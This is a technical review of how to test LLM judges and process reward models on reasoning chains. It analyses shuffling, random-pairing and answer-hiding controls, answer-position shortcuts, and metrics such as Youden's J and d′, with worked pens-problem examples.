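Tu and colleagues required their judges to rule only on the answer, and they argue that a judge makes a mistake when it rejects a right answer only because the reasoning is bad. Zhang and Wu argue that when the reasoning is part of what the system delivers, a judge can be right to reject the whole output because part of it is false.

Researchers have written prompts for both policies. Under the prompt in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), the judge must mark a proof wrong for any calculation error or logical flaw. Under the one in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the judge may reject only for a specific error that changes the answer, and must accept when unsure. Given the pens chain with the false first line and the right answer, a judge should reject it under the first prompt and accept it under the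 second.

The same rejection can therefore be right or wrong depending on the question. Zhang and Wu's main prompt asked the judge to check the reasoning, so it was right to reject a corrupted chain. Its failures under that prompt are the 42 to 66 percent of corrupted outputs it still accepted, excluding the few where the corruption was invalid. The neutral prompt asked only whether the answer was supported. Because the evidence and answer hadn't changed, any change in verdict meant that one of the two verdicts was wrong. The figure of 10 to 22 percent, though smaller, is thus more worrying for someone who only wants to know about the answer.

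In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked four judges whether the answer followed. The judges passed 78 to 99 percent of the solutions. Madiraju considers this defensible because a reader can often infer the missing step and the judges didn't have to check that every step was there.

Errors in natural chains often don't invalidate the argument for the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 chains that contained an error but reached the right answer. Eight errors were in an abandoned line of thought or were later repaired, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two chains lacked a valid argument for the answer. A judge that rejects any chain containing an error would reject all 24, while one that checks whether the argument supports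 the answer should reject two.

Asking for separate verdicts on the answer and the chain avoids having to choose one policy for every use. Someone selecting answers can use only the first verdict, and someone collecting chains for training can require a pass on both. *HotpotQA* (2018), the paper that introduced the data set, already scores the answer and the supporting facts separately. It also has a joint score, which multiplies the two precisions together and the two recalls together, then combines the products. A system with full marks on one part and half marks on the other gets a joint score of 0.5, whichever part was lower.

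## What shuffled and randomly paired chains can show

Zhang and Wu tested a judge by making single claims in the reasoning false. Shuffling changes only the order of the steps, and random pairing puts an intact chain beside an unrelated claim. Both can be weaker tests than they look. A shuffled chain keeps most of what a verifier could use, whether it checks steps or takes shortcuts, and some tests with random pairs would give the same result for every possible verifier.

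### What a shuffle leaves in place

The shuffled pens chain, 30 ÷ 5 = 6; 12 × 3 = 36; 36 − 6 = 30, uses the 30 before calculating it. But shuffling doesn't change the chain's length, vocabulary or final answer, or whether each calculation is correct.

A verifier that scores length or vocabulary should give both versions the same score, and so should one that checks each calculation separately. Suppose the discount step is wrong and the error carries through, so that the shuffled chain reads 40 ÷ 5 = 8; 12 × 3 = 36; 36 − 6 = 40. The last line is false in any position. A verifier that only checks the arithmetic line by line will reject this chain and accept the shuffled version of the sound one, so shuffling doesn't remove its discrimination gap. It does some real checking, but it doesn't check whether one step follows from another.

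LLM judges are fairly good at checking one step at a time. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step correct. A language model then replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. Three judges saw the steps up to that point and said whether the last one followed. They caught between 83 and 95 percent of the replacements and wrongly rejected between 10 and 30 percent of the original steps.

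The same judges were much more likely to report errors in whole chains. When Mittal and Arike asked them to find the first faulty step in a complete solution, they reported an error in 40 to 55 percent of the flawless solutions. A judge might therefore reject half of a set of shuffled chains for reasons unrelated to their order, so the result means little without the rejection rate for the same chains in their original order.

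A strong judge can also put the steps back in order. In the pens chain, 36 and 30 are each the result of one line and an input to another, so only one sequence is possible. A judge that rebuilds this sequence and checks it has done everything a checker should do, and may then accept the shuffled chain. The right verdict depends on the judge's instructions, since someone who wants a readable proof would reject the chain.

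PRMs can't do this, because they score each step without access to later ones, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains. If the first line is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 and the 30 is only derived in a later line, a low score for the first line would be correct.

Some random shuffles also leave a chain valid. If each of n steps depends on the one before it, only one of the n! possible orders is valid, which is 1 in 6 for three steps and 1 in 120 for five. Chains with independent steps have more valid orders. *EST-PRM* used only orders that respect the dependencies. A full shuffle can produce both valid and invalid orders, so researchers studying short chains have to remove the valid ones before counting acceptances as mistakes.

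### Answering from a shuffled chain

Most of the 2026 evidence on shuffling comes from models that answer questions, not from verifiers. Researchers alter a finished chain, give it to a model along with the question, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, did this with three open models, each reading chains it had written itself. They used problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, programming problems from CodeElo, and science questions from GPQA Diamond. After the chain they added words such as "Thus, the answer is" to make the model answer at once, because a model that can write more first can solve the problem again. With no chain, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.3 percent of the AIME problems right when it could write freely and none when it had to answer immediately.

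The table gives accuracy in percent with immediate answers.

| Test and model | Original chain | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, OLMo 32B | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME, GPT-OSS 120B | 91.3 | 90.9 | 62.2 | 4.0 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| CodeElo, OLMo 32B | 55.9 | 46.3 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| CodeElo, GPT-OSS 120B | 50.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 21.8 |
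| CodeElo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 27.2 | 0.0 |

Shuffling lines lowered performance on CodeElo by between 2.5 and 9.6 percentage points. The drop of less than half a point given in the paper's summary applies to the AIME problems. A chain about a program often contains parts of the code, and code depends on the order of its lines.

In mathematics, shuffling may do so little harm because the chains keep repeating the answer. One of the paper's example chains reaches the answer 70 and then states it seven times, in lines such as "Thus answer 70". The answer stays readable however the whole lines are reordered. The experiments with GPT-OSS on AIME allow a closer look because they combine shuffling with the removal of other information.

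| Change to the chain | Lines in order | Lines shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Right answer masked | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| All letters deleted | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| All letters and the right answer deleted | 58.7 | 46.7 |

Accuracy is strikingly high, at 83.3 percent, for chains with no prose and no order, which are little more than shuffled equations. It drops to 46.7 percent when the answer is also removed, so a large part of the result came from finding the answer among the equations. The accuracy lost to shuffling also rises from 0.4 points to 12 as the chain's other contents are removed, so order seems to help when the model has less other information to use.

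The second row is the most relevant to verifiers, since it hides the answer and keeps the prose. Shuffling lowered the score there by only 2 points, but the model may not have reasoned through the jumbled lines, because masking the answer can leave the last calculation almost intact. In the example chain, 21 + 49 = 70 becomes 21 + 49 with a blank after it, so the model only has to add two numbers. The figures are also less precise than a sample of 300 chains would suggest, because the chains cover just 30 problems, and the ten chains for each problem tend to succeed or fail together.

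A control with random words is harder to interpret. Chen, Liao and colleagues replaced each word with one drawn at random according to the chain's word frequencies, and accuracy on AIME fell below 4 percent for all three models, compared with 62 to 90 percent when the original words were shuffled. If the replacements came from the same chain, such a large gap would be surprising, because a chain that states its answer seven times would usually still contain it. If they came from many chains pooled together, the control shows only that a model needs words from the right chain.

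Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found the same tolerance on multiple-choice questions. One model wrote the chain and a model from the Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4 family, sometimes the same one, answered from it. In one of their eight set-ups, with 1,500 questions, the results were as follows:

| What the model sees with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chain | 49.9% |
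| Words in random order | 69.6% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Original chain | 84.2% |

The chain added 34.3 points. When its sentences were shuffled, 98 percent of that gain remained, and when it was reduced to a bag of words, 57 percent remained. Keeping the words in groups of three preserved 83 percent of the gain.

Explicit answer statements can't explain this, because accuracy hardly changed when Wang and Wei deleted every sentence that declared the answer, whether or not they also shuffled the remaining sentences. Encyclopedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the benefit came from something specific to the reasoning. But a chain that argues for one of the listed options contains clues to that option in many places, even without saying "the answer is C". Accuracy declined steadily as they cut more of the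 chain from the end, which is consistent with clues being spread throughout the text.

### Where the answer appears

Moving steps around also moves the answer, and smaller models are very sensitive to its position. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) showed how this can mislead a study that corrupts parts of a chain to find out which steps matter. Garcia took solutions to GSM8K problems that end with a line such as "The answer is 24" and corrupted parts of them by changing plus signs to minus signs, raising numbers by one, and making similar edits.

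Corrupting the last third of the chain lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 97 to 21 percent, while corrupting the first or middle third did no harm. The last third includes the answer line, so the edit can turn "The answer is 24" into "The answer is 25", which the model then repeats. Without that line, the same corruption lowered accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent, so the larger drop doesn't show that the late steps matter most.

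The drop therefore shrank from 76 points to 4, or about 19-fold. The exact ratio is uncertain because the second drop is so small. Of 300 problems, 18 got worse and 6 got better, which is compatible with a true drop of about 1 to 7 points. Even if the true drop were 7 points, removing one line would have reduced the effect about tenfold.

Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line independently. The table gives the share of correct answers for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and for the newer Qwen3-8B.

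| Reasoning | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100% and 100% | 40% and 35% |
| Wrong | 95% and 99% | 2% and 5% |

Correct reasoning made little difference when the answer line was right. When the answer line was wrong, fewer than half of the answers were right even if the reasoning was correct. The lower left cell corresponds to the pens chain that begins 12 × 3 = 46 and still ends in 6. A model that only has to answer should say 6, but a verifier that read the chain in the same way would approve a false step.

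This tendency is weaker in larger models. In a related test with sound reasoning and a wrong answer line, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the wrong line every time, a 14-billion-parameter Phi model did so 30 percent of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 1 percent of the time. The tests used different versions of the chains, so the decline may not be quite as smooth as it looks.

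Deleting the answer line also caused a problem. When Garcia replaced it with "Let me verify this computation", the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the answer with a minus sign in 94 of 100 cases, and corrupting the end of the chain made it more accurate. A more neutral sentence removed most of this effect, though the model's accuracy remained low. Edits that hide the answer therefore need to be tested separately on chains that are otherwise intact.

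*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tests whether shuffling a chain's steps lowers accuracy because it moves the answer. It compares GSM8K chains in which every step is shuffled with chains in which the step containing the answer stays at the end and only the others are shuffled. Keeping the answer step at the end recovered 99 percent of the lost accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 93 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so almost all of the loss came from moving the answer rather than from reordering the other steps.

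These two models mostly copied whichever number came last in a phrase that sounded like an answer. When Liu added a wrong number after the right one, the models gave the wrong number between 87 and 95 percent of the time. Copying also kept the models from doing arithmetic they were capable of. When the steps were sound but the chain ended with a wrong number, the Qwen model was right 8 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when Liu cut the chain off before the answer.

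The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model copied Liu's wrong number only about 10 percent of the time but always followed Garcia's wrong answer line. This is probably because Liu added a false answer statement to the chain and kept the right one, while Garcia replaced the right one. A model may pick correctly between two stated answers and still fail to detect that the only stated answer contradicts the reasoning.

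Shuffling lowers accuracy more when there is no number to copy. On GSM8K, chains with shuffled steps kept 68 to 87 percent of the accuracy gain from an intact chain. On a logic task with lettered answers, they kept 44 percent for Qwen and 21 percent for Llama. Liu had predicted this drop, though the logic task also requires a different kind of reasoning from GSM8K. Arithmetic results alone don't show how much step order matters in general.

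### Scrambled chains as a reward

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use shuffling to decide which solutions to reward in training. They want a solver whose answer depends on its reasoning. Earlier methods measured this dependence by cutting steps or inserting errors, which changes the information in the chain as well as its structure. CRoS reorders the lines without changing their content.

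The score works as follows. A copy of the solver from before training reads the question and the chain, and ℓ(s) is the average log-probability it gives to the tokens of the solver's answer. The method then makes M scrambled versions of the chain and computes

F = ℓ(s) − (1/M) · Σ ℓ(s̃ⱼ),

where s̃ⱼ is the j-th scrambled version. Suppose the average log-probability of the pens answer is −0.1 with the original chain and −0.5 and −0.3 with two scrambled ones. Then F = −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. A high F means that the answer becomes less likely when the lines are out of order.

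To make sure that each scramble is thorough, CRoS discards any whose Kendall's rank correlation with the original order is above a set limit. This correlation is the number of pairs of steps still in their original order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, the order 3, 1, 2 keeps one pair and reverses two, so its correlation is (1 − 2) / 3 ≈ −0.33.

During training, the solver writes a group of solutions to each problem. The method ranks the correct ones by F and adds a bonus that rises in equal steps from −λ for the lowest to +λ for the highest. With three correct solutions, the bonuses are −λ, 0 and +λ. Wrong solutions get no bonus, so the solver can't gain from a chain that is sensitive to order but leads to the wrong answer.

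CRoS shuffles every line of the chain, including any line that states the answer, so its score can still depend on where the answer appears. If the answer was in the last line, moving that line could make the answer less likely even when the order of the other steps has no effect on the model. Liu's two small models behaved this way, and the main solver in Yu and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, is not much larger. Recomputing F with the answer line fixed at the end would show how much of the score comes from the answer's position.

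The score may also favour some kinds of chain over others that are equally good. A chain that repeats its answer in several lines would tend to get a low F, since a copy of the answer will land near the end of almost any scramble. A chain with independent steps, such as one that prices pens and erasers separately, may lose less from scrambling than one in which each step depends on the one before.

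On 500 problems of kinds not seen in training, the solver's accuracy was 46.8 percent when trained with CRoS, 43.8 percent with the best rival measure, and 41.8 percent with a reward for right answers alone. The standard error of each figure is about 2.2 points, so the lead over the rival could be chance. The difference was larger when Yu and colleagues added hints to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain acknowledged the hint in 34.0 percent of cases with CRoS and 20.2 percent with the strongest alternative. These gains are a reason to use the reward, but they don't show whether F measures dependence on the steps or on the position of the answer.

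### From answering to judging

Applying these results to verifiers is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. A model that only has to answer can ignore the order of the steps without losing accuracy, as long as the answer or the last calculation is somewhere in the text. Order is relevant when a judge has to say whether the steps are valid. But a judge that re-solves the problem should tolerate shuffling as well as the answering models did.

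The closest published test of selection is in *Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Models chose among ten solutions by confidence, using measures such as the average log-probability of a solution's tokens. Shuffling the sentences before computing confidence changed average accuracy over five data sets from 51.8 to 50.1 percent for Qwen3-8B, from 32.0 to 30.1 percent for a Llama model and from 32.4 to 34.6 percent for a Phi model. Kim and Kim conclude that confidence mainly reflects local fluency.

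That conclusion needs better data. If selecting by confidence does no better than chance in the original order, shuffling can't make it worse. Phi's selections on GPQA Diamond were right 21.7 percent of the time in the original order, below the 23.9 percent that Kim and Kim give for choosing at random. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 had no room to change and stayed at 95.6 percent. On GPQA Diamond, where it might have had room, it fell from 52.0 to 44.4 percent after shuffling. The averages in the paper's text also differ from those in its table. And confidence is a by-product of writing text, while a verifier is trained or instructed to judge.

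*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gave shuffled chains to LLM judges and classified the judges' written reasoning as either tracing the steps or solving the problem independently. In one example, GPT-5.4 solved the problem itself and described the disordered steps as merely "not ideal". One would expect this re-solving from a strong model with space to reason. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and the classification is uncertain, since human and model labels agreed in 73 of 100 cases.

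A judge that re-solves the problem needs only the final answer, so the test must hide that answer to reveal anything about the steps. In the pens chain, deleting the 6 isn't enough, because 30 ÷ 5 still gives the answer. The whole last step has to be removed, and the judge then has to say whether the remaining steps are sound in the order given. No published experiment seems to have tested current LLM judges on fully shuffled chains with the answer hidden, so nobody knows how far answering models' tolerance for shuffled steps extends to judges that can't compare answers.

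The order of steps can still matter when a language model is learning to reason. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) altered the chains used to train a solver. Shuffling, deleting or inserting steps lowered the solver's accuracy far more than changing the content within steps. A model may need ordered examples to learn to write a chain, yet still be able to pick the answer out of a disordered one.

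### Random pairing and the one-in-eight result

Xu and colleagues swapped the questions and gave their reward models both halves of each mismatched pair. Random pairing is a much weaker test when the classifier receives only one half.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, train language models on texts with three parts: a context, some reasoning, and a short claim that a program can check. A small classifier, which they call a consistency head, averages the model's internal activations over one part and predicts the program's label. The classifier's errors count towards the model's training loss, so the model learns to make the label readable from that part's activations.

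In the simplest data, each of eight hidden states has its own reasoning text and a claim that follows from the state. If the eight claims are all different and a tester pairs each reasoning text with one of them at random, a classifier that predicted the claim perfectly before will now be right about one time in eight. This drop does not prove that the classifier had relied on a real link between reasoning and claim.

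But the result is the same for any classifier that sees only the reasoning. Let g(r) be its prediction for reasoning r, and let the label Y be equally likely to be any of K claims, whatever r is. Then

P(g(r) = Y) = Σₖ P(g(r) = k) · P(Y = k) = (1/K) · Σₖ P(g(r) = k) = 1/K.

With eight claims, a perfect reasoner scores at chance, 12.5 percent, and so does a classifier that counts words or one that always predicts the first claim. The test can reveal a leak, for instance if the random claim reaches the classifier, but it can't show what the classifier has learned.

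So it matters which parts of the text reach the classifier. These language models read from left to right, and the claim comes after the reasoning, so the activations over the reasoning contain nothing about the claim. The proof applies to any head that averages only over those activations. Such a head can still get information about the context, because the context comes before the reasoning. Ananthula and Kumarappan also describe an attention mask that stops the claim from drawing on the context directly, but they used it only in some of their experiments on the board game Go.

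Random pairing becomes informative when the classifier sees both the reasoning and the claim and has to say whether they match. A perfect classifier would reject seven out of eight random pairs, since one in eight matches by chance. A classifier that ignored the claim would accept random pairs as often as true ones. Pairing the pens chain with the claim "each person pays 5 dollars" would be one such test.

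The one-in-eight floor also assumes that the random labels are evenly spread. If label k has probability qₖ and the classifier predicts it with frequency pₖ, the expected accuracy is Σₖ pₖqₖ. In the Go experiments, the label is one of ten ranges for the probability of winning, and the two extreme ranges cover 56 percent of positions. If those two are equally common and the other eight share the rest equally, a head whose guesses follow the same distribution scores about 18 percent on random pairs, and one that always guesses the same extreme range scores 28 percent. The head trained on real labels reached 81.1 percent, far above both. A model without that training reached 25.1 percent, which is no better than a constant guess.

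### Swapping what the classifier reads

The same study has controls that are much more useful. In its experiment with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, each example has a theorem, a proposed proof, a sentence or so of reasoning about the proof, and a claim that Lean accepts or rejects it. The label comes from Lean itself. Consistency heads that averaged over different parts of the text gave these results on 200 test examples:

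| Head | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reads the reasoning | 100% |
| Reads the proof | 100% |
| Reads the full text | 100% |
| Reads the wrong part | 52% |
| Trained on random labels | 41% |
| Model trained without the head's loss | 51% |

The head scored 52 percent on the wrong part of the text, which shows that the label can't be read from just any part. It scored 41 percent with random labels, so the capacity to memorise training examples isn't enough to produce a high score. The 41 percent is slightly below chance, perhaps because many examples share the same wording and one arbitrary association therefore causes several errors.

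The best control pairs a proof with reasoning that supports the opposite verdict. In one example, the theorem states that p and q are both true and the proof is correct, but the reasoning is taken from another example and explains that a proof of p alone isn't enough. Other cases pair a broken proof with reasoning for accepting it. The verdict of the head that reads the reasoning matched the reasoning in 100 percent of these cases and the proof in 1 percent. These figures were reversed for the head that reads the proof. They add up to slightly more than 100, so a couple of the 200 examples may not have contained a real conflict.

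Unlike a random pairing, this swap makes different classifiers give different answers. It also exposes a clear shortcut. The head that reads the reasoning matches Lean's verdict on every ordinary example, but it would approve almost any broken proof that came with an approving sentence. Recognising the wording alone is enough for a perfect score, because Ananthula and Kumarappan drew the reasoning from small pools of prewritten wordings, five for each way of breaking a proof and four for each subject.

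The swap gave less clear results with real Go commentary. After training, the heads followed the swapped commentary in 52 to 55 percent of cases and the original position's label in 14.5 percent. In the remaining third or so, they followed neither. A test that counted only agreement with the original label would not have shown this.

In a fact-checking experiment, Ananthula and Kumarappan gave a model some evidence, a statement and a verdict token, then changed the evidence and kept the statement. A head that averaged over the full text followed the new evidence 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 39.0 percent for one that averaged over the evidence alone. The unchanged statement can't explain why the first head's predictions changed, although Ananthula and Kumarappan attribute its high accuracy to cues in the statement. That head may have had access to the verdict token, and if the altered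 examples carried the new verdict, it could have read it there.

### Right labels beside the wrong explanation

A head can also be right when the reasoning it is supposed to read is about something else. In another experiment, the model saw a short program and had to describe it, with labels for properties such as running time and type of algorithm. Mean coupling, the study's term for how well the heads can recover these labels from the activations, was 98.6 percent with the training and 28.6 percent without it. The written explanations were fluent but described other programs. For selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item in a list, the model gave the right running time in its structured labels, but its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the wrong running time.

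Only about 18 percent of the explanations that Ananthula and Kumarappan reviewed stated the right running time, although guessing among three options would give 33 percent. A score below chance usually means that something is pushing the answers away from the truth. Here it was probably the training data, because the team deliberately paired programs with explanations of other programs. A model that learns from such pairs will describe the wrong algorithm, and will get the running time right only when both algorithms have the same one.

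They also weighted the head's loss up to 10,000 times as heavily, which changed neither the coupling nor the text. The head was already perfect after the first pass through the data, so there was nothing left for its loss to correct. They conclude that no weighting of this loss can make the explanations faithful. But the training examples rewarded the wrong explanation, so the experiment can't show what the same loss would do alongside examples that reward the correct one.

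For using such a head as a verifier, its failure to detect bad explanations matters more than what caused them. The program comes before the explanation in the text, so activations over the explanation can carry information from the program. The head can therefore predict the right labels regardless of the explanation's content. For example, it would output the correct running time for selection sort even if the explanation given to the user described adding up a list.

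## Controls that separate checking from shortcuts

No single edit rules out every shortcut, so a good test starts with competing explanations for a verifier's accuracy, then uses edits for which those explanations predict different results.

### Five accounts and eight edits

Five accounts cover most of the behaviour described so far:

- **Checking the steps.** The verifier judges whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it.
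- **Reading the final answer.** It judges whether the stated answer looks plausible, for example because it is a whole number of dollars.
- **Following length or style.** It prefers chains that look like the correct ones in its training data.
- **Re-solving.** It works out its own answer and compares that with the chain's answer.
- **Checking local arithmetic.** It confirms that each equation is true, but not that the equation uses the right numbers.

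In the table's setup, each question has one correct chain and one faulty chain, in which a false calculation leads to a wrong answer. The verifier gets no reference answer and should accept a chain only if every step is valid in the order given. The first six edits apply to both chains, and their entries show what happens to the discrimination gap. The last two edits turn a correct chain into a faulty one, and their entries show the verdict.

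| Edit | Checks steps | Reads final answer | Follows length or style | Re-solves | Checks local arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden | Gap stays | Gap goes | Gap stays | Gap goes | Gap stays |
| Steps removed | Gap goes | Gap stays | Gap goes | Gap stays | Gap goes |
| Chain shuffled | Gap goes | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Chain mismatched | Gap goes | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap goes | Gap stays |
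| Text paraphrased | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Length-matched filler added | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| One error inserted, same wording and length, new answer | Rejects | Rejects only if the answer looks odd | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects only a false calculation |
| Wrong step, right answer | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects only a false calculation |

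The hidden-answer control removes the whole last step. The shuffling control keeps the answer at the end of the chain. The length control adds filler so that the correct and faulty chains are the same length.

A gap can disappear because the verifier rejects both chains or because it accepts both. A verifier that checks steps rejects both mismatched chains, and it rejects both shuffled ones unless it puts the steps back in order. If it accepts both, something has gone wrong. The results therefore need to include the two acceptance rates as well as the gap.

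Real verifiers may also combine strategies. If hiding the answer shrinks a gap from 60 points to 35, the verifier probably uses the answer but can still separate many of the chains without it.

### Why the gap matters more than the mean score

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct chains and 30 percent of faulty ones, and an unusual layout lowers both rates by 20 points. The gap between the rates is still 60 points, so the verifier separates correct from faulty chains as well as before. In a set with equal numbers of each, however, the mean acceptance rate falls from 60 to 40 percent, which looks like a strong reaction to the layout.

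Statisticians know the discrimination gap between acceptance rates as Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing LLM judges and show where it comes from. Let T be the share of correct chains a judge accepts, F the share of faulty ones, and x the true share of correct chains. The judge then accepts a share

y = T · x + F · (1 − x) = F + (T − F) · x.

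If one solver is right 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent, a judge with a gap of 60 points will score them 6 points apart. A judge with no gap will give both solvers the same score, however many chains it accepts.

Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on correct and faulty chains, equals (J + 1) / 2, so it carries the same information as J. As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* explains, the ProcessBench score is instead the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which stays low if either one is low. On the hardest of ProcessBench's four data sets, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's data recognised 95.0 percent of the sound solutions but located only 4.0 percent of the errors. The ordinary mean of these is 49.5, and the harmonic mean is 7.7.

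The gap is less reliable when acceptance rates are near 0 or 100 percent. A verifier that accepts 10 percent of faulty chains can't accept 20 points fewer, so an edit that makes it stricter can shrink the gap without affecting its ability to tell sound chains from faulty ones. The measure d′, which Cai and colleagues used for judges of image questions, is a useful second check because it partly corrects for this.

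### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Two verifiers judge the same chains, first intact and then shuffled.

| Verifier and chains | Correct chains accepted | Faulty chains accepted | Gap | Mean acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, intact | 90% | 30% | 60 | 60% |
| A, shuffled | 80% | 75% | 5 | 77.5% |
| B, intact | 85% | 35% | 50 | 60% |
| B, shuffled | 83% | 34% | 49 | 58.5% |

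Verifier A's mean acceptance rises when the steps are out of order, and its gap almost vanishes. Its d′ falls from 1.81 to 0.17, so A becomes less able to separate the chains as well as more lenient. That ability depended partly on something about the order of the steps.

That doesn't prove that A checks the steps. A strict checker would reject most shuffled chains, but A accepts about three quarters of the shuffled faulty chains and even more of the shuffled correct ones. A may have learned that faulty chains tend to change direction abruptly between neighbouring lines. Shuffling makes every chain abrupt, which would hide that cue. Or A may accept by default when the input is unlike anything in its training data. To support the claim that A checks steps, we would need to see it reject matched errors in ordered chains, including errors that leave the final answer right.

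Verifier B hardly reacts to shuffling. It could be using any of the four shortcuts, or it could be a checker that restores the order before judging. Three further tests would narrow this down:

1. **Hide the last step.** If B's gap collapses, B was using the answer. Mismatched chains can then show whether it compares the answer with the question, as re-solving requires, or only looks at the answer itself.
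2. **Insert a false calculation without changing wording or length.** If the gap survived the first test but B accepts this error, B is probably following length or style.
3. **Insert a true calculation that uses the wrong number.** In the pens chain, the last line could become 30 ÷ 6 = 5, which divides the bill among six people instead of five. If B rejects false calculations but accepts this one, it is checking only local arithmetic.

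If the test also hides the final step, the last of these errors must be in an earlier step. If B rejects both kinds of error with the final step hidden, the best remaining explanation is that it checks the steps and can reorder them.

### Inserting an error without leaving other clues

Many benchmarks insert errors in ways that also change the chain's length or wording. For example, Song and colleagues' instructions for making faulty chains allow changes to the question, several steps, or the number of steps. This produces a wide range of errors, but a verifier may recognise some faulty chains by their extra length.

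In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) used automatic filters to keep each faulty step close to the correct one it replaced. The faulty step had to be between half and twice as long as the correct one, with an embedding similarity between 0.5 and 0.9. Its normalised edit distance, which measures how much of the text differs, could be at most 0.35. If they divided by the length of the longer text, the edit-distance filter limits length more tightly than the length filter does, because the longer step can be at most 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5, times as long as the shorter.

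That still allows length to act as a cue. The published examples also raise doubts about how strictly the filters worked. In one, the original step only counts the odd and even faces of a die, while the faulty version from late in training works through the whole problem. The two texts share too little wording to meet the limit.

The error itself is useful, though, because a verifier that checks only local arithmetic would accept it. The faulty step takes a plain average of two probabilities, 2/6 and 1/6, although the first case happens a third of the time and the second happens two thirds of the time. Each calculation is correct, but the result is 1/4 instead of 2/9.

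A stricter method is to use chains whose correctness depends on the question. For example, two invented questions both involve buying twelve pens at 3 dollars each. In the first, eight people share the bill after a 4-dollar discount, and in the second, four people share it after an 8-dollar discount.

| Chain | Beside the first question | Beside the second question |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36; 36 − 4 = 32; 32 ÷ 8 = 4 | Correct | Faulty |
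| 12 × 3 = 36; 36 − 8 = 28; 28 ÷ 4 = 7 | Faulty | Correct |

Let a(q, c) be the probability that a verifier accepts chain c beside question q. Its gap over the four cases is

½ · [a(1, 1) + a(2, 2)] − ½ · [a(1, 2) + a(2, 1)].

If the verdict depends only on the chain, a(1, 1) equals a(2, 1) and a(2, 2) equals a(1, 2), so the gap is zero. The chain's length, style, local arithmetic and the look of its answer therefore can't produce a gap. Checking whether the chain's numbers match those in the question can't produce one either, because both questions contain the same numbers.

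A verifier can still succeed by solving the problem itself and comparing final answers, but removing the last step largely prevents this. The second line, 36 − 4 = 32 or 36 − 8 = 28, is still right for only one of the questions, and there is no final answer to compare. The verifier could compare intermediate results with its own solution instead, but on a chain this short that is close to checking it.

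This design covers only errors that misuse a condition, so a full test also needs false calculations and invalid inferences. Each of these errors should be paired with a harmless edit of the same size, such as changing 12 × 3 to 3 × 12. If the harmless edit lowers acceptance as much as the error does, the verifier is reacting to the change itself. When a language model writes the errors, it should also rewrite the correct chains, so that its style appears in both correct and incorrect chains.

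### Testing for re-solving

Re-solving the problem can be a sensible way to verify an answer. The verifier in *ODSA* (2026) sees only the problem and a proposed answer, "with no supporting work". It is instructed to try to refute the answer and, if every attempt fails, to solve the problem itself before accepting. Such a verifier can't be misled by the style of the reasoning, but its approval is not evidence that the steps are sound.

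A baseline prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) instructs the verifier to inspect the solution step by step without writing its own. But the prompt also refers to an expected answer and tells the verifier to use it to find faulty steps. A model could follow that instruction by first comparing the solution's answer with the expected one, then looking for a step to blame. Prompts like these can't guarantee how a model reaches its verdict.

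If a judge grades a response by re-solving the question, it should grade poorly on questions it can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *No Free Labels*, using responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. They measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With no reference answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.62 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on the rest. Phi-4 scored 0.48 and 0.07. Yi 1.5 34B scored low on both, at 0.23 and 0.26.

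Hard questions might simply be harder to check, which would produce the same pattern even if the judge wasn't re-solving them. But when Llama had a correct reference written by a person, it scored 0.74 on the questions it could answer and 0.72 on those it couldn't. The questions it couldn't answer were therefore not much harder to grade once it had the solution. The references contained worked steps as well as answers, so this doesn't show which of the two the judge had been missing.

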